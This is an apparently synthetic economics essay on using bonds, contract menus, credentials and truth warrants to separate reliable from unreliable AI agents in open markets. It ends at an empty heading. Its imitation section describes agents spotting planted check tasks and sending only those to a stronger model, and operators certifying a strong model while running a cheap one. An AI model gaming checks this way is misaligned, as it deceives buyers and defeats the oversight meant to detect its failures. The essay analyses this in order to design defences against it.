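# Mechanism design for separating reliable from unreliable AI agents in open markets

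## Why buyers cannot tell reliable AI agents from unreliable ones

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone. It searches, writes, calls other software and sometimes pays for help. Some agents sell their services to people and other agents in markets that anyone may enter, where buyers have trouble telling which agents do good work. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing market rules that give participants reason to act on what only they know. It could help by having each agent choose from a set of contracts written so that good and bad agents choose differently. People disagree about whether this can work without a baseline rule for everyone. Some think a well-priced set of contracts is enough. Others expect bad agents to copy the choices of good ones, trust track records more than contracts, or want rules that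 nobody can opt out of.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case. A planning agent preparing a contract review searches a public registry and hires another agent that advertises the skill of summarising indemnification clauses, which set out which party covers the other's losses. A few seconds later it receives a clean, well-organised summary and adds it to the final document. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of who indemnifies whom. The planner had no reason to check the summary, because there was no error message or timeout.

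Errors compound when agents hire agents that hire other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

Buyers cannot rely on an agent's own account of its ability, because language models judge their own competence poorly and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Testing helps, but good tests are expensive, and a seller can replace the model soon afterwards without changing the advertisement. A second agent's opinion is less useful than it seems, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect substantial demand for information about agents' performance, with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) playing a large part alongside word of mouth. They also think buyers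 are right to worry that sellers will game the benchmarks.

### What agents publish about themselves

Two open standards govern most of what an agent can state in its advertisement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets a program called a server offer tools to a language model. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find and call one another. MCP is widely used, and MCP's software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

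In June 2026 Mittal tabulated what an advertisement could express under each standard. Both had a place for how to call the agent or tool, but neither had one for how often the work succeeds, the conditions that make success less likely, the evidence behind the claimed success rate, the date when that claim expires, or any signal of trust. A reliable agent and one that overstates its abilities could therefore publish identical advertisements.

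MCP has had a new release since then, on 28 July 2026, but the gap remains. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by its name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and optional annotations about behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many revisions, but none adds a reliability field. One adds a "freshness hint", which covers how long a client may keep its copy of a server's tool list and is unrelated to the age of any test of the tools. MCP also has no way to report the planner's problem after the fact. It has one kind of error for malformed requests and server faults, and another for failures during execution, such as a date in the wrong format. Neither covers a well-formed summary that names the wrong party.

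A2A has not changed over the same months. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, and Lumar's *A2A agent card* still listed that as the published version on 26 August. An A2A agent describes itself on an "agent card" with its name, provider, version and skills, and each skill has a description, keywords and sometimes example prompts. The reference in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". This is the closest the card comes to describing reliability, and it includes no number. Google's own registry validates cards before indexing them, but Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains that this checks their format against the published specification.

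Several groups are building on top of the standards. A2A cards may carry signatures, which help a client verify who issued a card and that nobody has altered it (*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*). A2A also permits extensions, and MolTrust (2026) uses one to offer trust scores for agents. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol* (Fane, 2026), a draft separate from A2A despite its name, proposes a behavioural trust score whose inputs the agent cannot report about itself. The optional Trust Manifest in *AI Catalog*, a format for listing agents and tools, covers identity, compliance attestations (signed statements by third parties), provenance and signatures. Much of this is useful for establishing who an agent is and what software it ran, but the agent in Mittal's example could have proved its identity and still mixed up the parties.

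MCP's experience with annotations suggests that adding a reliability field would not solve the problem. Annotations are short labels by which a server can declare, for instance, that a tool only reads data and never deletes any. According to a post on Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), when the maintainers discussed the original proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". They decided to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to distrust hints from servers they do not already trust. A field for success rates would have the same problem, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time can report 95% as easily as an agent that succeeds 95% of the time.

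### Incapable agents and dishonest ones

Here, an unreliable agent is one that succeeds less often than a reliable agent at the tasks it sells. Unreliable agents may be low-skill, meaning they cannot do the work well, or opportunistic, meaning they can but cheat when cheating is profitable, for instance by running a cheaper model than advertised or skipping the checks they promised.

Economists call the first problem hidden type, or adverse selection. The seller has some fixed quality that the buyer cannot see, and the market may attract low-quality sellers. The problem with the opportunist is hidden action, or moral hazard, where the buyer cannot see what the seller does after the deal. Shahidi and colleagues mean hidden action when they describe the classic principal-agent problem as stopping self-interested agents from shirking.

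An agent's success rate may not show whether it is low-skilled or opportunistic. Suppose an opportunistic agent succeeds 95% of the time when it tries, but deliberately delivers worthless work on a little over a quarter of its tasks. Its overall success rate is 70%, the same as that of a low-skill agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks while always trying its best. The difference matters when failure is penalized, because a low-skill agent can only pay the penalty or stay out of the market, while an opportunistic agent can also start doing the work properly.

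Mittal is mostly concerned with incapacity, where the typical overclaiming agent sincerely believes its own mistaken claims. (Mittal also cites security research on MCP servers that follow the protocol correctly but behave differently from what they advertise, which is closer to opportunism.) Sincere error doesn't fit the usual economic model, in which an agent's *type* normally means what it knows about its own reliability and the buyer does not. An agent that wrongly believes it succeeds 95% of the time lacks this knowledge, and will choose a contract meant for reliable agents in good faith. The operator, who may have logs of past failures, is often more likely to know how reliable the agent is.

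### The market for lemons in numbers

Hidden quality can hurt more people than the buyer who ends up with a bad product. George Akerlof gave the standard explanation in 1970, using the market for used cars and its "lemons" (bad cars), and Mittal applies it to AI agents.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a buyer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Half of the sellers are reliable agents, which succeed 95% of the time, and half are unreliable agents, which succeed 70% of the time. Buyers compete for agents, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Each agent also has an outside option, which is the amount it could earn per task elsewhere. A reliable agent might earn this from a client that already knows its work.

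| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 70% |
| Average worth of a task to the buyer | 9.5 | 7 |
| Outside option | 8.5 | 6 |

If buyers could tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, they would pay 9.5 for the former and 7 for the latter, and everybody would trade. Because they cannot, they offer every agent the average, 8.25. Reliable agents can get 8.5 elsewhere, so they leave. Buyers now face only unreliable agents, and the price drops to 7. The unreliable agents stay because they can get only 6 elsewhere.

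Nobody gains when reliable agents leave the market. A reliable agent produces work worth 9.5 in this market and earns 8.5 outside it, so every task it takes elsewhere wastes 1. Some buyers would pay 9 for its work but have no way to find it. Even the unreliable agents are worse off, earning 7 instead of 8.25, because buyers no longer mistake them for reliable ones.

The market does not always collapse. If a share *s* of the sellers is reliable, the average worth of a task is 7 + 2.5*s*, which reaches 8.5 when *s* is 0.6. At that share, the reliable agents accept the average price and the market survives, though they still subsidise the unreliable ones. Mittal's version of the argument also allows for either outcome, depending on how the average price compares with the better sellers' outside option.

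When there are more than two grades of quality, the better agents leave the market in stages. Suppose there are equal numbers of agents with success rates of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95%, and each can earn 0.2 less elsewhere than its work is worth here. The average price is again 8.25, so the top three grades leave, since even the 85% agents can earn 8.3 elsewhere. The price then falls to 7.5, and the 80% agents leave because they can earn 7.8 elsewhere. That lowers the price to 7.25, and the 75% agents leave to earn 7.3. Only the 70% agents remain.

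Reliable agents can also disappear even if no operator leaves the market. Suppose an operator could raise its agent's success rate from 70% to 95% by spending 1 more per task on a better model and careful checking. The work would be worth 2.5 more to the buyer. But the buyer cannot see the improvement and pays the same price as before, so the operator doesn't make it, and other operators don't either, for the same reason.

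This argument is theoretical. Mittal reports no measurements from a live agent market and does not establish how far this process has gone in today's registries. The argument does imply that, for buyers to tell agents apart, a reliable agent needs a way to show its quality that an unreliable one would not find worth copying.

### Ways of telling agents apart

Economists have three remedies for hidden quality. In *signalling*, the agent, which knows its own quality, proves it by doing something that a lower-quality agent would find too costly to copy. In *screening*, the buyer, which does not know the agent's quality, moves first by setting a test or offering a choice, and learns from the agent's response. A buyer might, for example, include a task whose answer it already knows. *Reputation* is what buyers infer from an agent's past work, and it gives the agent a reason to perform well because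 poor work could lose it future business. Mittal proves, in a simple model, that buyers cannot use free, unverified claims to tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, but can use a test if faking a pass costs enough.

A *menu* is a form of screening in which each agent chooses one contract or rule set from several, and the buyer learns about the agent from that choice. In the market above, the menu might have two contracts. A *plain contract* pays a fixed price. A *guaranteed contract* pays that price plus a *premium*, but the agent must deposit a sum of money, the *bond*, which it loses if a check finds that its work failed. An agent that expects to fail often should be less willing to risk the bond.

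The outcome is *separating* if reliable and unreliable agents choose different contracts, which lets the buyer tell them apart, and *pooling* if they choose the same contract and the buyer learns nothing from the choice. The lemons market is pooling because both types post the same advertisement at the same price.

A menu of contracts that separates agents while keeping them all in the market must satisfy two kinds of condition. An *incentive constraint* requires that each type prefer the contract meant for it, so an unreliable agent must not do better by taking the guaranteed contract, nor a reliable one by taking the plain contract. A *participation constraint* requires that each type do at least as well in the market as outside it. The average price of 8.25 was 0.25 too low to meet the reliable agent's participation constraint, which was enough to unravel the market.

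### Three meanings of enforcement

"Enforcement" can mean at least three different things. Advocates of menus often say that nobody is forced into anything, but whether that is true depends on what "force" means.

A platform or government can impose a *binding rule*, which no participant can opt out of. For example, it could require every agent in the market to post a bond.

It can instead impose a baseline, called an *enforced default*, on agents that choose nothing. An agent can escape the baseline only by picking another contract. MCP has something close to this. If a server attaches no annotations to a tool, clients are supposed to assume that the tool can change things, may destroy them, and interacts with the outside world. To be treated less cautiously, a server has to declare otherwise. However, according to the maintainers' post, clients vary in how strictly they follow these assumptions,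 so for many servers the default is largely unenforced.

The remaining sense of enforcement is holding an agent to terms it chose. If an agent takes a guaranteed contract and the work fails, someone has to make it forfeit the bond. The MCP maintainers draw a related distinction between hints, which inform decisions, and contracts, which enforce them. They argue that a label that is useful only when true belongs in a part of the system that can compel compliance, such as the authorisation layer. A promise to pay for failures is useful only when true, so it needs the same kind of enforcement.

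A menu without enforced defaults imposes no universal rule, and no baseline on agents that choose nothing. An agent that likes neither contract can decline to sell under them. But someone must still hold agents to the contracts they sign, because an unreliable agent that expects to keep its bond after a failure will take the guaranteed contract and the premium with it. Requiring everyone to honour their contracts is arguably a universal rule too, but unlike an order to post a bond, it leaves the content of the contract to the agent.

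Besides authority, collecting the bond requires someone to hold the money and someone to detect the failure. The planner in Mittal's example could not have claimed a bond even if the other agent had posted one, because it never detected that the summary was wrong.

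## The case that a priced menu of contracts separates them

Suppose for now that someone trustworthy holds the bonds, and that checks find every failure and report no false ones. Unreliable agents fail more often than reliable ones, so they lose their bonds more often, and the same bond costs them more. If the premium is more than the bond costs a reliable agent but less than it costs an unreliable one, each agent reveals its type by choosing the contract that pays it best, without anyone having to inspect it first.

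Economists have argued this way for about fifty years. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who cannot see how productive their applicants are. If less productive people find a degree harder to earn, employers can learn something from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied insurers who don't know which customers will have accidents. An insurer can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low one, and people who expect few accidents will choose the partial cover. (They also found that competition between insurers can make such an offer unstable, which is a worry for rival platforms too.)

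Both arguments assume *single crossing*, which means that meeting a given requirement costs the unreliable type more than the reliable one. A bond satisfies this condition because each extra unit of bond costs an average of 0.30 for an agent that fails 30% of the time, but only 0.05 for one that fails 5% of the time. A flat registration fee does not satisfy it, since an unreliable agent will pay a fee of 2 as readily as a reliable one if being taken for reliable is worth 2.5 per task.

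Offering two contracts that differ only in pay won't work either, since every agent takes the better-paid one. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about contracts that give the agent a fixed share of the buyer's gain. Every agent picks the highest share, so the buyer might as well offer only that. Menus become useful when their contracts involve a trade-off that agents judge differently. The paper constructs markets with just three types of agent in which the best menu earns the buyer far more than the best single contract, and the advantage grows in proportion to the number of actions open to the agent. These are extreme cases, built to show how large the gap can get.

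### Setting the bond

If the menu separates the agents in the market described earlier, buyers will pay 7 under the plain contract and 9.5 under the guaranteed one, so the premium *D* is 2.5. The bond is *F*. The platform destroys forfeited bonds, so neither the platform nor the buyer profits from reporting a failure.

Under the guaranteed contract, an agent's expected loss per task is the bond *F* times the share of its tasks on which a failure is found. A reliable agent expects to lose 0.05*F*, so it accepts the contract if the premium *D* is at least that much. An unreliable agent expects to lose 0.30*F*, so it declines if *D* is less than that. With a premium of 2.5, the bond must therefore be more than 8.33 (2.5 divided by 0.30) and at most 50 (2.5 divided by 0.05) for the contract to separate the two.

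| Bond | Reliable agent's average earnings under the guarantee | Unreliable agent's average earnings under the guarantee | Who prefers it to the plain contract at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.25 | 8 | Both |
| 10 | 9 | 6.5 | Reliable agents only |
| 40 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Reliable agents only |
| 60 | 6.5 | −8.5 | Neither |

The general rule is:

*D* ÷ (unreliable agents' found failure rate) < *F* ≤ *D* ÷ (reliable agents' found failure rate)

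Some bond satisfies this whenever unreliable agents have the higher found failure rate. (The rule uses found failures because an undetected failure costs the agent nothing, so checks that miss failures call for a larger bond.)

The menu separates agents at a failure rate of *D* ÷ *F*, the premium divided by the bond. With a premium of 2.5 and a bond of 10, an agent accepts the guarantee if it fails less than 25% of the time. The platform can choose a cut-off between the types' failure rates without knowing those rates exactly or what share of agents are reliable.

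The more the types differ, the more room there is for error in setting the bond. In the example, the largest workable bond is six times the smallest because unreliable agents fail six times as often as reliable ones. If the two types instead succeeded 95% and 94% of the time, the difference in worth would be only 0.1, and the bond would have to be between 1.67 and 2.

When the premium equals the difference in worth, as it does here, and checks find every failure, the smallest bond that works is always less than the task is worth to the buyer. A bond of 8.34 on a job worth 10 is small enough that a platform could plausibly require it.

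### What reliable agents pay for separation

A bond of 40 satisfies both incentive constraints, but reliable agents would still leave the market, because they would average 7.5 under the guarantee and can get 8.5 elsewhere. They stay only if 9.5 − 0.05*F* is at least 8.5, so the bond can be at most 20. Only bonds from just above 8.33 to 20 therefore separate the types and keep both in the market.

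Within that range, a smaller bond is better, because reliable agents fail 5% of the time however hard they try, and the platform destroys the bond each time. A bond of 10 costs them 0.5 per task, while the smallest workable bond costs them about 0.42 and leaves them 9.08. Each task that reliable agents took elsewhere after leaving the market wasted 1, and the menu saves a little under 0.6 of that. Unreliable agents earn 7, as they did after the collapse.

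Reliable agents bear this cost only because unreliable ones might copy them. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes a similar burden in markets where sellers can communicate quality only through their asking price. A seller with a good item has to ask a price high enough that no seller with a bad item would want to ask the same, even if a lower price would otherwise have suited both buyer and seller.

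In some markets, destroying bonds costs too much. In the previous example with six grades of agent, each grade could earn just 0.2 less elsewhere than its work was worth. A bond large enough to stop the 70% agents from posing as any higher grade would cost the higher grade at least 0.42 per task on average, so all five higher grades would still leave the market.

Paying forfeited bonds to the buyer would remove the waste. Suppose every agent charges 10 and refunds 10 if the work fails. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time then earns 9.5 on average, one that succeeds 70% of the time earns 7, and every grade in between earns exactly what its work is worth. Buyers wouldn't need to know which agent they had hired. However, a buyer would gain 10 by claiming that good work had failed. Destroying the bond removes that incentive, though it wastes the money.

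The argument so far has treated failure rates as fixed, which is right for low-skill agents, but a bond also changes how opportunistic agents behave. If an agent that can succeed 95% of the time delivers worthless work on a guaranteed task, its chance of losing the bond rises from 5% to 100%. With a bond of 10, this costs the agent an extra 9.5 on average, so cheating is worthwhile only if it saves more than that, and few shortcuts on a task worth 10 save that much.

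### Mittal's proof

The same reasoning works for demands other than bonds, and Mittal proves a general version. In Mittal's model, agents are reliable or unreliable, and each knows its own type. Buyers pay more to agents they think more likely to succeed. The gain *g* is how much more buyers pay an agent they know to be reliable than one they know to be unreliable. In the market above, *g* is 2.5.

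Mittal's first theorem is that free claims cannot separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. Suppose buyers paid more for agents that advertised "95% reliable" than for agents that advertised "70% reliable". Every agent advertising 70% could earn more by advertising 95% instead, at no cost, so all of them would switch, and buyers would go back to paying every agent the average price.

Mittal then gives each agent an earlier chance to become reliable by paying some cost. Under free claims no agent pays it, for the reason that stopped the operator in the earlier example, and all the agents end up unreliable. (The proof also needs each agent to be too small a part of the market to change the average price.)

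The second theorem adds a credential, such as a certificate for passing a test. A reliable agent can get it for a cost *c*ₕ, and an unreliable agent can get it only by paying *c* more. An outcome in which the credential separates the two types exists if and only if

*c*ₕ ≤ *g* and *c*ₕ + *c* > *g*

The credential must cost reliable agents no more than they gain from being recognised as reliable, and cost unreliable agents more than they would gain from being mistaken for reliable ones.

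To see that these conditions are sufficient, suppose that only reliable agents hold the credential and buyers pay accordingly. A reliable agent keeps the credential because giving it up would save *c*ₕ but lose *g*. An unreliable agent doesn't acquire it, since it would cost more than the *g* the agent would gain. Buyers therefore judge every agent correctly, and nobody has a reason to change.

The conditions are also necessary. Free claims cannot separate the types, so the credential must, which means that exactly one type holds it. If the credential were worth having at the higher cost unreliable agents face, reliable agents would want it too, so the one type that holds it must be the reliable one. Reliable agents will hold it only if the first condition is met, and unreliable agents will go without it only if the second is.

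The bond is a special case. Its average cost is 0.05*F* to a reliable agent and 0.30*F* to an unreliable one. With a gain of 2.5, Mittal's two conditions require a bond of more than 8.33 and at most 50, as before.

Separation also restores the incentive to invest in reliability. Mittal shows that an agent will now pay to become reliable if the improvement costs no more than *g* − *c*ₕ, which is 2 with a bond of 10. The operator who could make an agent reliable for 1 per task now gains by doing so, because the improved agent averages 9, or 8 after paying for the improvement, compared with 7 before.

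Mittal also simulated a market of this kind, with success rates of 0.55 for unreliable agents and 0.92 for reliable ones, and averaged the results over 24 random seeds. Half the agents began as reliable. Over many rounds, each chose whether to pay for reliability and what to advertise. When claims were free, hardly any agents were still paying for reliability after a few rounds, and buyers' success rate had dropped to 0.55. When faking cost 1.5 times the gain from it, the success rate stayed near 0.92 and about 58% of agents paid to be reliable. When Mittal varied the cost of faking, *c*, overclaiming dropped from a majority of agents to almost none once *c* passed the gain, *g*.

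This simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't measure any real agent. Mittal chose the success rates, queried no language model, and assumed the market had a way to tell right answers from wrong ones without error. Mittal also programmed the agents to do whatever had become most profitable, so it is not surprising that they switched sharply at the point the theorem predicts. Mittal acknowledges these limits.

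### Staking money on a claim

A similar proposal came out of research on false news. Van Alstyne's *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* (2023) argues that most remedies, such as fact-checking and filters, put the burden on platforms and audiences, who know less than a claim's author about whether it is true. A *truth warrant* puts the burden on the author, who deposits money behind the claim and loses it if the claim turns out to be false. Thinkers50's *The Price of Lies* describes a version for political advertising, in which a campaign would put up a large sum as an "honest ad pledge" and an independent fact-checker would settle disputes.

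*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) credits Van Alstyne with the theory that such a stake can separate true claims from false ones, and applies it to an online shop. A product advertised as high quality sells for 8. It costs the seller 4 to make if it is high quality and 2 if it isn't, so an honest seller of good products earns 4 and a cheat earns 6. A seller who attaches a warrant also deposits 8, and forfeits the deposit if a buyer successfully challenges the claim.

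If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the cheat earns 6 − 8*p* on average. That is less than the honest seller's 4 once *p* is above one quarter. A stricter standard appears in *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by Mehta, Nichols, Mazar and Van Alstyne. It requires that cheating lose money outright, so the stake must exceed the cheat's profit divided by the chance of being caught. With Lei and colleagues' numbers, this would take a *p* above three quarters. The lower threshold is enough for a seller who could sell good products instead. The stricter one is the right test for a fraudster who has nothing honest to sell and would otherwise stay away. (Both works also test warrants on participants, one on language models and the other on people.)

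Warrants are voluntary, so a cheat can decline to attach one. If buyers purchased the product anyway, the cheat would keep the full 6 and warrants would not deter cheating. The theory therefore works only if buyers treat a missing warrant as evidence about quality. In Lei and colleagues' separating outcome, buyers reject any claim of high quality that has no warrant, though they still buy cheap products sold openly as low quality. Sellers of good products then attach warrants because they could not sell them as high quality otherwise. Likewise, buyers of agents' services have to notice which agents declined the guarantee and pay them 7. If buyers keep paying 8.25, they lose 1.25 on every plain contract.

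A warrant differs from a bond on an agent's work because a seller knows whether a product is good, while an agent usually doesn't know whether a particular answer is right. An honest seller always gets the warrant money back, so the stake can be as large as the seller can afford. A reliable agent acting in good faith still loses one bond in twenty, which limits how large the bond can be.

Reputation can serve as the stake instead of money. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) analyses sellers who grade their own goods with only their reputation to lose. Buyers can rely on the grades as long as the item is worth less than a limit proportional to the seller's reputation. Bonds have the same limitation. A bond of 10 deters unreliable agents when the premium is 2.5, but not when a more valuable job carries a premium above 3, so a platform has to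 require larger bonds for more valuable jobs.

### Letting agents choose their own test

A menu can also offer a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) considers a regulator that approves or rejects proposals, such as new drugs. Each applicant has a private estimate of how likely its proposal is to work. The regulator wants to give promising proposals a lenient test, so that it rejects few good ones, and doubtful proposals a strict test, so that it approves few bad ones. It can't just ask applicants for their estimates, because they would all give high ones to get the lenient test.

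Their solution attaches different payoffs to the tests. Each item on the menu is a test with a pass mark, a fee, and a reward for passing. Suppose the strict test passes 50% of proposals that work and 5% of those that don't, while the lenient test passes 80% and 20%. Passing either test earns 10, but the strict test costs 2 to take and the lenient one costs 4.5. One applicant is 90% sure that its proposal works, and another is 50% sure.

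| | 90% sure | 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the strict test | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance of passing the lenient test | 74% | 50% |
| Average gain from the strict test | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Average gain from the lenient test | 2.90 | 0.50 |

The lenient test helps both applicants, but it helps good proposals more than bad ones. It is worth an extra 2.85 to the confident applicant and 2.25 to the doubtful one. If it carries an extra fee of 2.5, the confident applicant pays for it and the doubtful one takes the strict test, as the regulator wanted.

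Shi and colleagues find every menu that works like this, for any number of types. An applicant's average gain from a given item falls in a straight line as its doubt about the proposal grows. To build a menu, the regulator first draws a curve of how much each type should gain. The curve must slope downwards, flatten as doubt increases, and never go below zero. The regulator then sets the fees and rewards so that each item's line touches the curve at the type it is meant for and lies below the curve everywhere else. Each applicant gains most from its own item, because every other item's line is below the curve at that applicant's type.

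With such a menu, the regulator makes as few errors as it would if it knew every applicant's private estimate. It doesn't need to know how many applicants of each type there are. The menu's extra cost over offering everyone the same contract can be as small as the regulator likes, because the curve can be almost straight. Confident applicants get much of their advantage from the easier pass mark, which costs the regulator nothing and spares it from rejecting good proposals.

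This works only if the regulator can set the rewards. If a market fixes them, as with approved drugs, the extra cost is no longer negligible and some types cannot be separated. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a menu with fixed rewards could separate only applicants who believed their proposals had at least a 64% chance of being ineffective.

Bonds of several sizes would work in much the same way. Suppose the market above also contained agents that succeed 85% of the time, whose work is worth 8.5. The platform could offer 7 with no bond, 8.5 with a bond of 5.1, and 9.5 with a bond of 12. The 70% agents would choose no bond, the 85% agents the smaller bond, and the 95% agents the larger one. By choosing a bond, an agent in effect reports its own failure rate, and it earns less on average if it exaggerates its reliability. Statisticians use the same principle in *proper scoring rules*,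 which pay forecasters so that they do best by stating the probabilities they believe. Shi and colleagues show that their menus are a kind of proper scoring rule.

They assume that applicants care only about their average gain, that the regulator knows how often each test passes good and bad proposals, and that applicants cannot tamper with the results. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for AI agents, since sellers can train their agents on a public benchmark. It is more plausible when the buyer keeps the test questions secret.

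### Could everyone ignore the guarantee?

Even if a separating equilibrium exists, the market may settle in a pooling equilibrium where every agent uses the plain contract. Suppose 70% of agents are reliable, so that the average price is 8.75 and reliable agents stay. Suppose also that buyers believe an agent offering a guarantee would be no better than average. They wouldn't pay a premium for a guarantee, so no agent offers one, and buyers never discover their mistake.

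The usual reply is the *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this criterion, buyers consider who could gain from an unexpected offer. Suppose an agent offers to post a bond of 10. If buyers took it for reliable and paid 9.5, a reliable agent would average 9, which is more than 8.75. An unreliable agent would average only 6.5, even if it fooled buyers. Only a reliable agent could gain from the offer, so buyers should believe it and pay the 9.5. Other reliable agents then follow, and the pool breaks up.

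Mittal relies on this argument to conclude that separation is the only reasonable outcome whenever the theorem's conditions hold. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the argument works only if the credential costs reliable agents less than the difference between 9.5 and the pooled price, which is a stricter requirement than costing less than *g*. If 90% of agents were reliable, the pooled price would be 9.25. A reliable agent would get only 9 by posting a bond of 10, so it would stay in the pool, and the intuitive criterion would not rule out pooling.

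Letting agents name their own bonds closes this gap. In the 90% market, where agents in the pool earn 9.25, an agent could offer a bond of 2. A reliable agent would then average 9.4 and an unreliable one 8.9, so again only the reliable one could gain. But once buyers pay unreliable agents 7 instead of 9.25, a bond of 2 no longer deters them from offering it too, and the bond has to rise above 8.33. Reliable agents then average about 9.08, less than they earned in the pool.

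With a cap on bonds, an equilibrium in which reliable and unreliable agents post the same bond can survive even stricter tests. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) studies strong and weak defenders who try to deter an attacker with costly signals of limited size. In one equilibrium, both types send the largest signal available. This equilibrium survives the D1 criterion, under which observers attribute an unexpected move to the type with the most to gain from it. The same could happen with bonds. Suppose 80% of agents are reliable and nobody can post more than 5. If everyone posts 5 and receives the average price of 9, reliable agents average 8.75 and unreliable ones 7.5. A reliable agent can't stand out by posting more, and an agent that posted less would look unreliable, since unreliable agents save the most by cutting the bond.

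The intuitive criterion also requires buyers to know roughly how often each type fails and what it earns, and to treat an unexpected offer as a calculated move. Agents must expect buyers to reason this way. Agents that sincerely overrate themselves make the inference unreliable, because they will offer the guarantee too.

A platform can avoid most of this by moving first. If it promises 9.5 to any agent that posts a bond of 10 and 7 to any agent that doesn't, agents no longer have to guess what buyers believe. Each compares the two offers using its own failure rate, and the pool never forms. But the platform now bears the risk of misjudging those rates. If it does, and unreliable agents post the bond, it pays 9.5 for work worth 7.

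## The case that imitation defeats the menu

The main objection to menus is that they sort agents by what they show, and an unreliable agent can copy what a reliable one shows. A bond, for example, separates agents by how often checks find fault with their work, and an unreliable agent may be able to lower that rate without working any better. A platform can therefore estimate both failure rates correctly and still pay 9.5 for work worth 7. A menu also makes copying more profitable, since it pays a premium to any agent that passes for reliable.

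### What an unreliable agent can copy

Free claims failed in Mittal's first theorem because any agent can easily copy words. Streb and Torrens make the same point about used cars, where a seller who means to cheat says "This car is great" and never "This is a lemon". An agent can copy the look of good work almost as easily. The summary in Mittal's contract review was clean and well organised, so a check for those qualities alone would have passed it.

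Good results on checks are harder to copy, unless the agent can tell a check from ordinary work. Suppose the platform checks agents by planting one task with a known answer for every nine genuine tasks. It charges ten times the usual bond for failing a planted task, so that an agent loses as much on average as it would if the platform checked everything. An opportunistic agent usually runs a cheap model that fails 30% of the time, but it can switch to a better model that fails 5% of the time and costs 1 more per task. Perhaps the planted tasks repeat, or look tidier than real ones, and the agent recognises 92% of them. If it sends those to the better model, it fails 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 30%, or 7%, of the planted tasks. Buyers' tasks still go to the cheap model, which fails 30% of them. This adds about 0.09 to the agent's average cost per task, while using the better model for everything would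 add 1.

A certificate shows that some model passed a test on an earlier date. An operator can enter a strong model for the test and run a cheap one afterwards, and a signature on the certificate won't reveal the switch, because the certificate is genuine. The agent also pays for the certificate once and uses it on many tasks. If passing for reliable is worth 2.5 per task, a certificate that lasts for 1,000 tasks deters unreliable agents only if it costs them more than 2,500 to get, and that threshold rises in proportion to the number of tasks. An expiry date would help, but the advertisements that Mittal examined had no place for one.

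An operator can also copy the underlying model. The simplest way is to rent the model that well-known reliable agents use and advertise the fact, although an agent's reliability also depends on its instructions, its tools and how carefully it checks its answers. The operator can also train a cheap model on a reliable agent's published work. A copy that learns the tone and layout without the accuracy will pass any check based on tone and layout. If it learns the accuracy too, the agent has become reliable and buyers are not harmed.

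### What imitation does to the bond

Suppose the unreliable agents in the market fail on 30% of tasks but are found to fail on only 7%. A bond of 20, the largest that reliable agents will accept, now costs an unreliable agent an average of 1.4 per task, down from 6. The premium is 2.5, so the agent gains 1.1 by taking the guaranteed contract, minus the cost of imitation.

The platform could respond with a larger bond. By the earlier rule, the bond must now be more than 35.7 (2.5 divided by 0.07) and at most 50 (2.5 divided by 0.05). If the unreliable agents reduce their rate of found failures to 5% or less, no bond separates them from reliable agents, because they lose it no more often.

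Even the range from 35.7 to 50 is no use in this market, because reliable agents would rather leave than post more than 20.

| Unreliable agents' found failure rate | Bond must be more than | Reliable agents' average earnings at that bond |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.33 | 9.08 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 8.88 |
| 12.5% | 20 | 8.5 |
| 7% | 35.7 | 7.71 |
| 5% | No bond separates | – |

Reliable agents can earn 8.5 elsewhere, so the menu fails once imitation lowers unreliable agents' detected failure rate to 12.5%. At that rate, any bond large enough to deter unreliable agents would also drive reliable ones away, even if the unreliable agents still look worse.

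Buyers are the first to lose. If half of the agents under the guaranteed contract are unreliable, the work is worth 8.25 on average, but the price is based on a value of 9.5, so buyers lose 1.25 per task. They get nothing from the forfeited bonds, which the platform destroys.

The price then falls. With a bond of 20, reliable agents were earning exactly 8.5 under the guarantee, so they leave if it drops at all. With a bond of 10, they can accept a price as low as 9, which buyers will pay if at least 80% of the agents under the guarantee are reliable. So if the two types are equally common, the contract can survive when one in four unreliable agents imitates, but not when all of them do.

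### Signs and the traits behind them

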